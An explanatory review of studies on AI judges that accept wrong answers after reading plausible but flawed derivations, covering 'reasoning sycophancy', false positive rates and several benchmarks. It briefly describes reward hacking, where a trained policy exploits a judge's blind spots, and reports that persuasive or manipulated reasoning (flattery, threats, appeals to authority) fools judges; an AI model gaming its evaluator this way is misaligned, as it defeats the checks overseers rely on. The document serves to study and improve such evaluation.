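# When reasoning AI judges follow the flawed arguments of the responses they evaluate

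## What a reasoning judge is and what it means to follow a bad argument

An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and another language model's response, then returns a score or a verdict on whether the response is correct. Developers adopted AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures miss much of what makes a free-form answer good. Many of those measures count the words a response shares with a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons of AI judges with human raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with the raters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

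Many AI judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and it is not obvious how this affects their errors. Reasoning at length may help a judge find a flaw it would otherwise miss, but the judge may also follow a confident, well-structured wrong answer step by step and accept it.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function. It takes the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference. It returns a result such as a score, a ranking or a label, and may also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In pointwise judging the model sees one response at a time, while in pairwise judging it sees two and picks the better one.

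The simplest pointwise judge decides only whether a response is correct. The response may be just a final answer, or it may include a derivation, the steps or explanation that lead to the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) write the two cases as J(q, a) and J(q, a, r), where q is the question, a the answer and r the derivation. Seeing r may help the judge because it shows where the answer came from, but r is also the only input that can introduce a bad argument.

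How likely a judge is to follow a bad argument depends a lot on whether its prompt contains the right answer, as it does in reference-based judging. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and an ideal judge marks the candidate by the reference it received. The task is then close to comparing two texts. In the prompt that *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) prints, the judge must disregard any intermediate reasoning, decide whether the final answer means the same as the reference, and finish with "True" or "False". A judge that obeyed these instructions exactly could not follow a bad argument, because the argument would not affect its verdict, but actual judges do not always obey them.

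In reference-free judging, the judge is not given a known answer and has to work out for itself whether a response is correct. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) call this a "distinct, harder task" in *SLMJURY*. Li and colleagues note that it suits open-ended questions for which nobody has written a reference. It is weaker in subjects the judge knows little about. Judges also normally work without a reference when a system generates many candidate answers to a new problem and keeps only those the judge accepts.

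### Measuring models and rewarding them

Verdicts have two main uses. They supply a reward or verification signal while a model is training or answering, and they score finished models on benchmarks (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *J1*). A wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts the model's score, but a wrong verdict in training does more lasting damage because it changes the model.

The policy is the model being trained. It writes responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy improving the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how the reward from the training judge keeps climbing while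 a separate, more capable judge starts to give lower scores.

Combining the two uses can also make the evaluation circular. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that this happens when one judge supplies the reward and a judge from the same family then grades the finished model. The second judge may well share the blind spots that the model has learned to exploit.

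### What reasoning adds

A reasoning judge is an AI judge that writes out a chain of thought before its verdict. Sometimes a prompt is enough to make a model do this. Some models have a thinking mode that the user can switch on, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judges with the mode on and off, keeping the prompt content the same. Laddha and colleagues instead vary how much the judge can write, giving their quick judges 10 tokens (words or fragments of words) and their reasoning judges up to 8,192. Whitehouse and colleagues train the reasoning itself. They give the judge pairs of responses for which they already know the better one and reward it for picking correctly, which reinforces the chains of thought that tend to precede correct choices.

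There are fairly strong reasons to expect a judge to give better verdicts if it reasons first. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take enormous effort, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and check the product. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Variation in Verification* to argue that verification should be studied as a separate ability. Such a check still takes several steps, and a judge that must answer in one word cannot write them down. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and re-examine the response for correctness, roughly as a careful human examiner should. A derivation also gives such a judge more to examine. Tu and colleagues compare the judge to an expert who treats an explanation as evidence and can find the line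 where it goes wrong.

Reasoning could also make a judge more likely to follow a bad argument. The judge writes its chain of thought with the response already in its prompt, so a longer chain gives it more opportunities to adopt the response's framing, choice of method and intermediate results. Tu and colleagues again compare judges to people, who may find a fluent but incorrect explanation persuasive when they have limited expertise. Checking an answer is also not always easier than solving the problem. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verification Mirage* that when no simple test is available, verification can become a second attempt at the same problem, this time with a plausible answer in view.

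In an early test, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 answers to ten mathematics questions, presented in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, and in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the question first. Yet in many cases its solution, which was supposed to be independent, contained exactly the mistake in the answers it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the question separately and then supplied that solution as a reference, the count fell to 3. Twenty judgments by a 2023 model are limited evidence, but they show that a judge can reason, improve on average, and still copy an error.

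### A worked example: the price of a coat

A shop cuts the price of a $100 coat by 20% and later raises the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The response under evaluation argues that the 20% cut and the 20% increase cancel, so the coat costs $100 again.

The answer is wrong because the two percentages apply to different prices. The cut takes off 20% of $100, which is $20, but the rise adds back 20% of $80, which is only $16. In general, cutting a price by a fraction x and then raising it by the same fraction multiplies it by (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x², which is less than 1 when x is greater than zero. Here x is 0.2, so the factor is 0.96 and the coat costs $96.

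Suppose a first judge writes, "The response identifies a decrease of 20% and an increase of 20%, which are equal and opposite. Taking $20 off $100 leaves $80, and putting $20 back gives $100, which matches the stated answer." The judge then accepts the answer. Its arithmetic is correct, but it took from the response the one assumption it needed to check, that both percentages amount to $20.

Unlike the first judge, a second judge gets its numbers from the question. It starts at 100, subtracts a fifth to get 80, adds a fifth of 80 to get 96, and rejects the response because its answer is 100. Its chain of thought is no longer than the first judge's and may well be shorter.

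The first judge followed the derivation. It accepted a wrong answer because its reasoning retraced the response's steps instead of checking them independently. Laddha and colleagues call this deference to the student's process "reasoning sycophancy." The coat example also shows why the instruction to "check each step" offers limited protection. A judge can confirm each line of the flawed argument on the argument's own terms without finding a contradiction.

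One possible remedy is to have the judge solve the problem first and then grade against its own solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) studies a procedure of this type. It reports that judging quality was only weakly related to the judge's ability to solve the questions under ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, and that the procedure strengthens this relationship. This is a drawback when the judge gets the problem wrong. A judge that itself believes the two percentages cancel will write $100 as its reference and then mark the wrong answer correct.

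### Three ways to accept the same wrong answer

When a judge accepts $100 for the coat, at least three explanations are possible, and the verdict alone does not distinguish them.

The judge may have followed the derivation. In that case, it would probably have rejected $100 if the response had offered no argument or a less convincing one.

The judge may instead share the response's misconception. If it would also answer $100 without seeing the response, the derivation didn't cause its error. Models share errors often enough for this to matter. When Jin and colleagues had models re-solve medical image questions without seeing a known wrong answer, the models made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

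Or the judge may be lenient with everything, accepting $90 or $140 nearly as readily as $100, with or without an argument. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a similar pattern among judges of feedback on faulty student programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback as valid but less than 25% of the invalid feedback as invalid. These figures fit general leniency, but they don't rule out the other explanations for any particular mistake.

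The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding the derivation should help a judge that follows it, but does nothing for a judge that would make the same error itself. A lenient judge needs a stricter standard, which may lead it to reject some correct responses. The three causes can also operate together in one model, and even in one verdict.

### Counting the errors

Leniency is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can't be detected by counting only accepted wrong answers. Detecting it requires both the true positive rate, which is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Discrimination is how well the judge separates correct responses from wrong ones, and one common measure of it is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Some studies report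 the true negative rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 responses, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted (of 80) | 68 | 80 |
| Wrong responses accepted (of 20) | 3 | 14 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 70% |
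| Discrimination | 70 points | 30 points |
| Right verdicts in total (of 100) | 85 | 86 |

Judge B has slightly higher accuracy, even though it accepts most of the wrong responses, because correct responses outnumber wrong ones four to one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge accepts wrong responses from the rate at which it accepts correct ones, because the difference does not depend on the proportion of correct responses. This difference, known in medical testing as Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses at random or accepts everything, and 1 for a perfect judge.

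When a judge's true positive rate (TPR) is not much higher than its false positive rate (FPR), a benchmark that uses it also understates the differences between models. If a model answers a share x of questions correctly, the judge will mark a share TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x) as correct. The measured difference between two models is therefore the real difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and another 60%. Judge A would score them at 50% and 57%, and Judge B at 85% and 88%, so the ten-point gap becomes seven points with Judge A and three with Judge B.

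The same arithmetic shows why a higher false positive rate in an experiment on reasoning doesn't by itself mean that the judge has become worse at telling right from wrong. If longer deliberation raises both the false positive rate and the true positive rate by ten points, the judge has only become more willing to accept responses. Its decision criterion, the amount of apparent support it requires before accepting, has fallen.

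Studies differ in which of the three explanations they can distinguish. Comparing a judge's quick and reasoned verdicts shows whether the two rates change, but researchers have to read the chains of thought or run further tests to learn why. Adding a derivation to a fixed answer isolates the effect of the text, but a rise in acceptance could still come from retracing the steps or from a laxer standard. To detect a shared error, researchers need to know how the judge answers without seeing the response. If it gets $96 alone and $100 with the response present, the response has influenced its answer, which is called anchoring.

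## The same judge with a short and a long deliberation

Laddha and colleagues directly tested how reasoning affects a judge by having small open models grade the same responses twice, once with room for little more than a word and once with room to reason at length. The term "reasoning sycophancy" comes from a case in their study.

Two models wrote the responses, a stronger one (Qwen2.5-32B) and a weaker one (Llama-3.1-8B). Each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks (three in mathematics, two in science and three in general reasoning), so each judge had 64,824 responses to grade at each deliberation length. A program determined whether each response was correct by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the known answer. The 16 judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size. Three judges always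 reason at length and would use up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, which leaves 13 to compare.

Phi-4, the most accurate judge, agreed with the program on 89.55% of responses when it had 10 tokens and on 87.17% when it had up to 8,192. With more tokens, some of the other judges became more accurate and others less accurate, depending partly on the subject. Short verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges in mathematics, while long verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 in general reasoning.

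### The judge that got worse

In mathematics, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, more than that of any other judge. Its accuracy fell from 96.01% to 85.50% on GSM-Plus, a set of 10,552 altered versions of grade-school word problems, and from 91.29% to 79.52% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

In an appendix on errors, Laddha and colleagues report that the short verdicts on word problems contained few mistakes, with no particular pattern. The mistakes in the long verdicts clustered on responses whose reasoning was partly right but whose final answer was wrong. The judge went through the response's chain of thought, accepted plausible intermediate steps and reached the wrong verdict, much like the first judge in the coat example.

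The same appendix gives an opposite case. In WinoGrande, the model must decide which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, and Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.43% to 94.55% when it could reason. The paper attributes the gain to the several steps needed to work out a pronoun, which do not fit into 10 tokens. It concludes that whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task, not on the judge's ability.

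### Was the judge really following the response?

The appendix describes the pattern in Qwen2.5-3B's errors but does not report how many wrong answers the judge accepted after reasoning, or what share of its chains of thought retraced the response. The only breakdown of errors covers three other judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) answering in 10 tokens. Between 60% and 65% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Those judges had no room to retrace the response in writing, so their tendency to accept must have another cause, perhaps general leniency.

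The published figures limit how large the effect on Qwen2.5-3B could have been. About 30% of the GSM-Plus responses were wrong. If all the additional mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, the judge's false positive rate rose by about 35 percentage points (the 10.5-point drop in accuracy divided by 0.30), which would be a severe failure. If they all came from rejecting correct answers, the false positive rate did not rise and the true positive rate fell by about 15 points. The appendix's description favours the first possibility, but the drop in accuracy fits either one or a mixture.

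Even when a judge reasons and then accepts an answer marked wrong, it may not have followed the response's flawed argument. The program that marked the answers treated two numbers as equal only if they differed by less than one part in a billion. If the key gives 3.3333 and the response gives 3.33, a judge that reasons may well decide that the difference is only rounding, while a judge that answers in one word may see two different numbers. The program would then count the reasoned verdict as the mistake. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misclassify a small fraction of answers because of their format.

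The results across benchmarks give some support to this kind of explanation. Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus when it reasoned, but only 0.2 on MATH. A larger share of the MATH responses was wrong, so a judge inclined to follow them had more opportunities to do so there. Qwen3-4B lost 6.2 points on GSM-Plus and 1.1 on MATH. For these two judges at least, something particular to GSM-Plus seems a better explanation than a general tendency to follow responses. Qwen2.5-3B, however, lost heavily on both benchmarks.

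The judges' instructions also complicate the interpretation. At both lengths, the prompt included the correct answer and, where the mathematical benchmarks supplied one, a worked solution. Both prompts also instructed the judge to consider only the final answer and ignore the reasoning steps. The longer prompt differed mainly by requesting an explanation before the verdict. If Qwen2.5-3B still followed the response, it did so despite having these instructions and the correct answer, which would make the problem hard to correct.

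But we can learn little about reference-free judging from the same set-up. When the prompt includes the answer key, 10 tokens are plenty for a verdict on a mathematical answer, but without the key a verdict that short is close to a guess.

Two lengths are also too few to show how the effect changes as deliberation gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models on solving problems, not judging answers, and raised their budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one began to outnumber changes from wrong to right only at about 7,000 tokens. A judge might likewise do best at some intermediate length, but Laddha and colleagues leave those lengths to future work.

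On WinoGrande, the judge already had the right option in its prompt, so it only needed to identify which option the response had finally chosen, without working out the pronoun itself. Qwen3-8B was correct 93.84% of the time in 10 tokens, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 88.36%, so Qwen3-4B's low starting point looks like a peculiarity of its short verdicts. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.55% to 75.49% when it reasoned. That drop is larger than Qwen2.5-3B's on any mathematical benchmark, even though reasoning was supposed to help on WinoGrande.

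Ability seems to matter more than the paper's conclusion suggests. In mathematics, the five judges that gained from reasoning all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and their short verdicts averaged less than 90% accuracy across the three benchmarks. The eight that lost accuracy all started above 94%. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that is right 96% of the time can gain at most 4 points but can lose many more. But it means that "reasoning hurts in mathematics" describes judges that were already good at comparing an answer with a key.

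### Pressure from instructions and from other judges

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether longer deliberation makes a judge easier to sway. They assigned each of five judges six personas in turn, including a lenient teacher and a strict academic reviewer, and measured the gap in accuracy between each judge's best and worst persona. Reasoning widened the gap for three judges and narrowed it for two.

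Phi-4-mini changed most. Its gap grew from 1.06 points with short verdicts to 11.74 with long reasoning, mainly because the strict persona led it to doubt and reject correct answers. The paper suggests that every extra token of reasoning is another chance for the persona to influence the judge. That may be true of Phi-4-mini, but it doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap shrank from 10.49 to 6.15 points. Llama's worst result came with short verdicts, when the lenient persona cut its accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59% because it began accepting wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. So a plausible derivation can sway a judge that writes no reasoning of its own, at least when its instructions ask for leniency.

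In a further experiment, three judges debated by first giving separate reasoned verdicts, then criticising each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. No group scored higher than its strongest member did alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, sampled with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.04% together, while one copy alone scored 87.81%.

In 35–40% of the debates where the three copies began in disagreement, incorrect reasoning from the others led a judge that had been right to change its verdict. This is better evidence that a bad argument can overturn a correct verdict than the description of Qwen2.5-3B, which gives no count. But these judges faced pressure that a response under evaluation doesn't apply, because the bad arguments came from fellow judges, who sometimes outnumbered the one that was right, and the prompt asked each judge to reconsider its verdict in light of theirs.

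### Studies in which reasoning helped

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports much more favourable results, using some of the same models. Its judges, Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and, in the main comparison, had no reference answer.

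With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.06% to 96.08% on the benchmark's reasoning pairs and from 60.09% to 78.78% on its difficult chat pairs. The smallest model also improved on the reasoning pairs, from 51.53% to 70.32%, but stayed below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, on difficult chat and safety.

The study also compares the two modes pair by pair, which reveals cases where thinking led to an error that overall accuracy could hide. Thinking corrected a wrong choice in 16.58% of the reasoning pairs and changed a right choice to a wrong one in 1.72%. Among difficult chat pairs, the figures were 22.53% and 3.96%. Thinking therefore cannot often have made the judge follow bad arguments that it would otherwise have resisted.

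The study's bias tests are more relevant to persuasion. In one, another model made the worse response longer and wordier. The 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts were consistent in 73.86% of cases without thinking and 83.48% with it. In another, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, and thinking raised consistency from 86.55% to 91.77%. But when the prompt named a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent on difficult chat pairs. None of these tests gave a wrong answer a better argument. Padding makes a response look more thorough, but that is only part of what makes a derivation convincing.

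Comparing pairs also protects the judge in a way that grading single responses doesn't. A pairwise judge cannot accept both responses, and it reads the wrong one next to a better one. Where the two disagree, the judge can see that there is something to check. A judge grading a single response sees only the claim that the coat costs $100, with no conflicting answer to prompt a check.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if swapping the order changed which answer it preferred. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy version of the test, while one capable model wrote all six in the hard version, so the differences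 there were subtle. The judges normally explained themselves before giving a verdict, but in a second run they were told to give only the verdict.

On the easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B worsened most, with its share of inconsistent pairs rising from 22.1% to 36.4%. On the hard pairs, 7 judges became less consistent and 6 became more consistent.

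The contrast is sharpest in mathematics. Explaining first made 12 of the 13 judges more consistent on easy pairs but 9 of the 13 less consistent on hard ones. Swapping the order of the responses changed DeepSeek-V3's preference in 49.0% of hard pairs when it explained first and in 27.7% when it did not.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, inconsistency on the hard pairs fell by 16.1%. This suggests that the criteria a judge uses may matter as much as how long it reasons. When the criteria are fixed, an individual answer has less influence on how it is judged.

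However, a judge can be consistent and still wrong, since it may choose the same persuasive wrong answer in both orders. Across the 13 models, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the measure), but a prompt that makes a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The verdict-only prompt may also have left some reasoning in place, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 normally think before they write any answer. In a separate test that varied reasoning effort directly, the open model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as effort rose from low to high.

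### Why the results differ

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared Qwen 3 judges with thinking on and off, without a reference, on three pairwise benchmarks. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. The mathematics result is the reverse of what Laddha and colleagues found for the larger Qwen 3 judges.

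The main reason is probably that the prompt contains the correct answer. Laddha and colleagues and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* both test Qwen3-4B, so its results in the two papers can be compared.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Source | Correct answer in prompt | Short verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 97.74% | 91.59% |
| MATH | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 93.80% | 92.66% |
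| WinoGrande | Laddha and colleagues | Yes | 71.43% | 94.55% |
| RewardBench, reasoning pairs | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* | No | 77.06% | 96.08% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat pairs | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* | No | 60.09% | 78.78% |
| RewardBench, safety pairs | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* | No | 84.19% | 87.70% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since one study graded single responses and the other compared pairs. Still, reasoning greatly improved accuracy where short verdicts were poor, and reduced it only where it was already above 90%. In mathematics, a reference answer and a chain of thought can partly serve the same purpose, because each gives the judge a correct answer to compare with the response. When *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gave the non-thinking judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its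 accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose from 77.06% to 85.65%, nearly half the gain from thinking. A judge that already has the answer gains less from reasoning, which can still introduce mistakes.

A judge can also make those mistakes without being misled by the response. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that reasoning did harm when the judge broadened its evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. A judge that abandons a correct verdict for this reason loses accuracy, as does one that follows a flawed derivation.

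The effect of model size also fits this explanation, though less well. In mathematics, the smallest judges gained from reasoning even when the prompt included the answer, presumably because they could not reliably make the comparison in one step. On difficult chat pairs without a reference, the smallest judge gained only about two points, perhaps because it could not do the necessary reasoning however long it deliberated.

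These comparisons give little reason to think that longer deliberation alone makes a judge follow the response. It plausibly did so for Qwen2.5-3B, but nobody has counted how often. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how much manipulated reasoning raised a judge's false positive rate. Increasing one judge's thinking budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced this effect from roughly 36 to 22 percentage points, which made the judge harder to mislead, though still easily fooled.

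## The same answer judged with and without its explanation

Another experiment changes the response instead of how the judge reasons. Researchers show the judge an answer to a question, first alone and then with a derivation, and compare the two verdicts. For the coat, the judge would first see only "$100", then "$100" with the argument that the two percentages cancel. The answer is wrong both times, so if the judge rejects it alone but accepts it with the argument, the argument is the likely cause.

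A single changed verdict could still be due to chance, because a judge that samples its words at random may judge the same prompt differently on another run. Over hundreds of answers, random changes should go in both directions, while derivations that sway the judge should shift its verdicts in one direction. Researchers also need to include correct answers, so that they can detect whether the judge is lenient in general.

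### Factual questions with a chain of thought

Tu and colleagues ran this experiment with ten judges on factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They also tested six judges on competition problems from MATH500. In the main runs, Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought and a short answer for each of 500 questions per set. The judges had no reference answer and were instructed to reply with only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

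One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The answer key lists Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B's chain of thought put the song on the wrong album, mentioned a fan with some connection to the band, and concluded that the girl was Amanda Kessel. The story is false but coherent, and Tu and colleagues think this kind of coherence misleads the weaker judges.

Their results need a small conversion. The paper has a column called "overconfidence", which it defines as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge accepts. That would be the false positive rate, but the figures only add up if the column gives a share of all answers. On Natural Questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right and 76.8% were wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers without the chains, it accepted 57.8% of them in total. It missed correct answers amounting to 3.6% of the total, so it accepted 19.6% that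 were right, and the remaining 38.2% is exactly the "overconfidence" figure. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the false positive rate:

38.2 / 76.8 ≈ 50% without the chain of thought, and 65.8 / 76.8 ≈ 86% with it.

The same conversion gives these rates for six of the judges. Each cell shows the rate without the chain of thought, then with it.

| Judge | False positive rate | True positive rate | Discrimination (points) |
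|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 35 → 10 |
| GLM4-32B | 61% → 83% | 97% → 99% | 35 → 16 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 56 → 28 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 62 → 48 |

Tu and colleagues class the first three as weak judges and the last three as strong ones, mainly by size and by how well they answer such questions themselves. The weak judges accepted many more wrong answers when the reasoning was included. Qwen3-8B rejected 193 wrong answers presented alone, but accepted about 170 of these when they were presented with the chain of thought. Some of those changes must be random, since the judges sampled their replies, but chance cannot explain a shift this large.

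The strong judges scored much higher when they saw the derivations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the answer key rising from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues read gains like this as a sign that strong judges can use a derivation as evidence. That reading is less convincing for Claude, which stopped accepting most of the wrong answers but also many correct ones. Its overall score rose because most of the answers were wrong. Of the six judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 separated right from wrong better with the derivations than without them, and its five-point gain may not mean much because the set had just 116 correct answers.

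GLM4-32B and GLM4-Z1-32B, a sibling trained to reason, are the most interesting pair for seeing whether reasoning protects a judge. The reasoning model was stricter in both conditions, but its false positive rate rose by 38 points, compared with 22 for its sibling. Part of this gap arises because GLM4-32B already accepted most wrong answers, so its rate had less room to rise. A more serious difficulty is that Tu and colleagues had all judges give verdicts without writing out any reasoning first, which they list as a limitation. The comparison therefore suggests that training a model to reason does not by itself make it a resistant judge, but it does not test whether reasoning before the verdict would help.

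In mathematics, a judge's accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the derivations, because it then accepted nearly every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the derivations. On 140 MATH500 answers, half of them wrong, seeing the derivations raised Qwen3-14B's false positive rate from 34% to 87%, but GPT-4o's only from 1% to 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1, supposedly another strong judge, accepted 83% of the wrong answers even without derivations, so a judge that is strong on factual questions may be weak elsewhere.

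### Better-written chains and broken ones

Even the strong judges did badly when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and chains of thought. On Natural Questions, showing the chains raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 17% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 18% to 94% when it judged its own answers. These judges had been good at telling DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones without the chains, but GPT-4o's discrimination fell from 77 points to 9 when it saw them.

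Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. That seems likely, but they did not measure its plausibility, and reasoning chains from two models differ in many ways. So they also edited Qwen3-8B's chains, using another sample of Natural Questions in which 44.8% of the answers were right.

To make a chain less fluent, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth orbiting the Sun every 365 days. To make it less factual, they falsified some of these sentences, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The edits left the argument for the answer intact. Qwen3-8B had accepted 63.0% of answers without a chain and 91.0% with the original chain. It accepted 61.0% when the four irrelevant sentences were added at the start, and 47.6% in the version with the most falsified sentences.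 GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% with the original chain to 18.4% with the irrelevant sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate barely changed.

The position of the irrelevant sentences also mattered. When they came at the end, Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0%. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument after an early mistake but forgive a late one.

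These results show that judges respond to how a derivation is written. They are weaker evidence that judges can find the faulty step in an argument, because no one inserted a faulty step. The paper also reports only the share of all answers accepted, not separate rates for correct and incorrect answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of answers when the irrelevant sentences came first, so it must have rejected nearly every correct answer.

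### Explanations that compete with an image

In Tu and colleagues' factual tests, a judge could only compare the derivation with what it remembered. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can also check an answer against an image. Its benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that are not there. A judge sees the image, the question and a candidate answer, but no reference answer, and chooses one of four ratings from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini wrote all 180 answers in the main set, 96 of which are wrong.

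Each answer appears alone and with several kinds of explanation, most 80 to 100 words long. One is the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini produced with the answer. Another is a plain explanation the model wrote afterwards, when told to explain why this is the answer. For a third, it rewrote the chain of thought using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats and appeals to authority.

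The 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation. Plain explanations lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, chains of thought by 13.8 and deliberate persuasion by 12.5. Judges accepted 36–39% of even the wrong answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added. Explanations also lowered the rejection rate for correct answers, by 10.7 to 11.6 points from 23.3%.

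Two controls help identify the cause. In the first, the judge read an empty explanation, a paragraph about "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" that could accompany any image. Judges became slightly more likely to reject answers, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. This result does not show that other kinds of empty text, such as a reasoning opener like "Thought process:", are harmless. In the second control, the judge read a chain of thought from a different question in the same field. All 14 judges became stricter, rejecting on average 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of correct ones. An explanation therefore makes judges more accepting only if it supports the answer being judged.

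Open models were the most affected, losing about 20 points under each kind of explanation. Four of the six proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, seemingly for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever text was added, and by about the same amount when the text was empty, so the content of an explanation made little difference. Luna became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with the empty text, which contained no information about the image. On a second set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations, so its resistance may be specific to the main set.

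To test whether the judges simply shared GPT-5.4 mini's misconceptions, Cai and colleagues had the model invent a plausible wrong answer to each of 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly, but persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected the invented answers from about 84% to 77%, and 11 of the 14 judges got worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by about 6 points. Shared misconceptions can therefore explain little of the effect on these questions, though the effect is smaller than on the main set.

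Images did help the judges. When Cai and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one in a run with 11 judges, the judges became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly all conditions. Without the images, they accepted about 40% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and about 63% of those that came with a plain explanation.

### Does persuasive language add anything?

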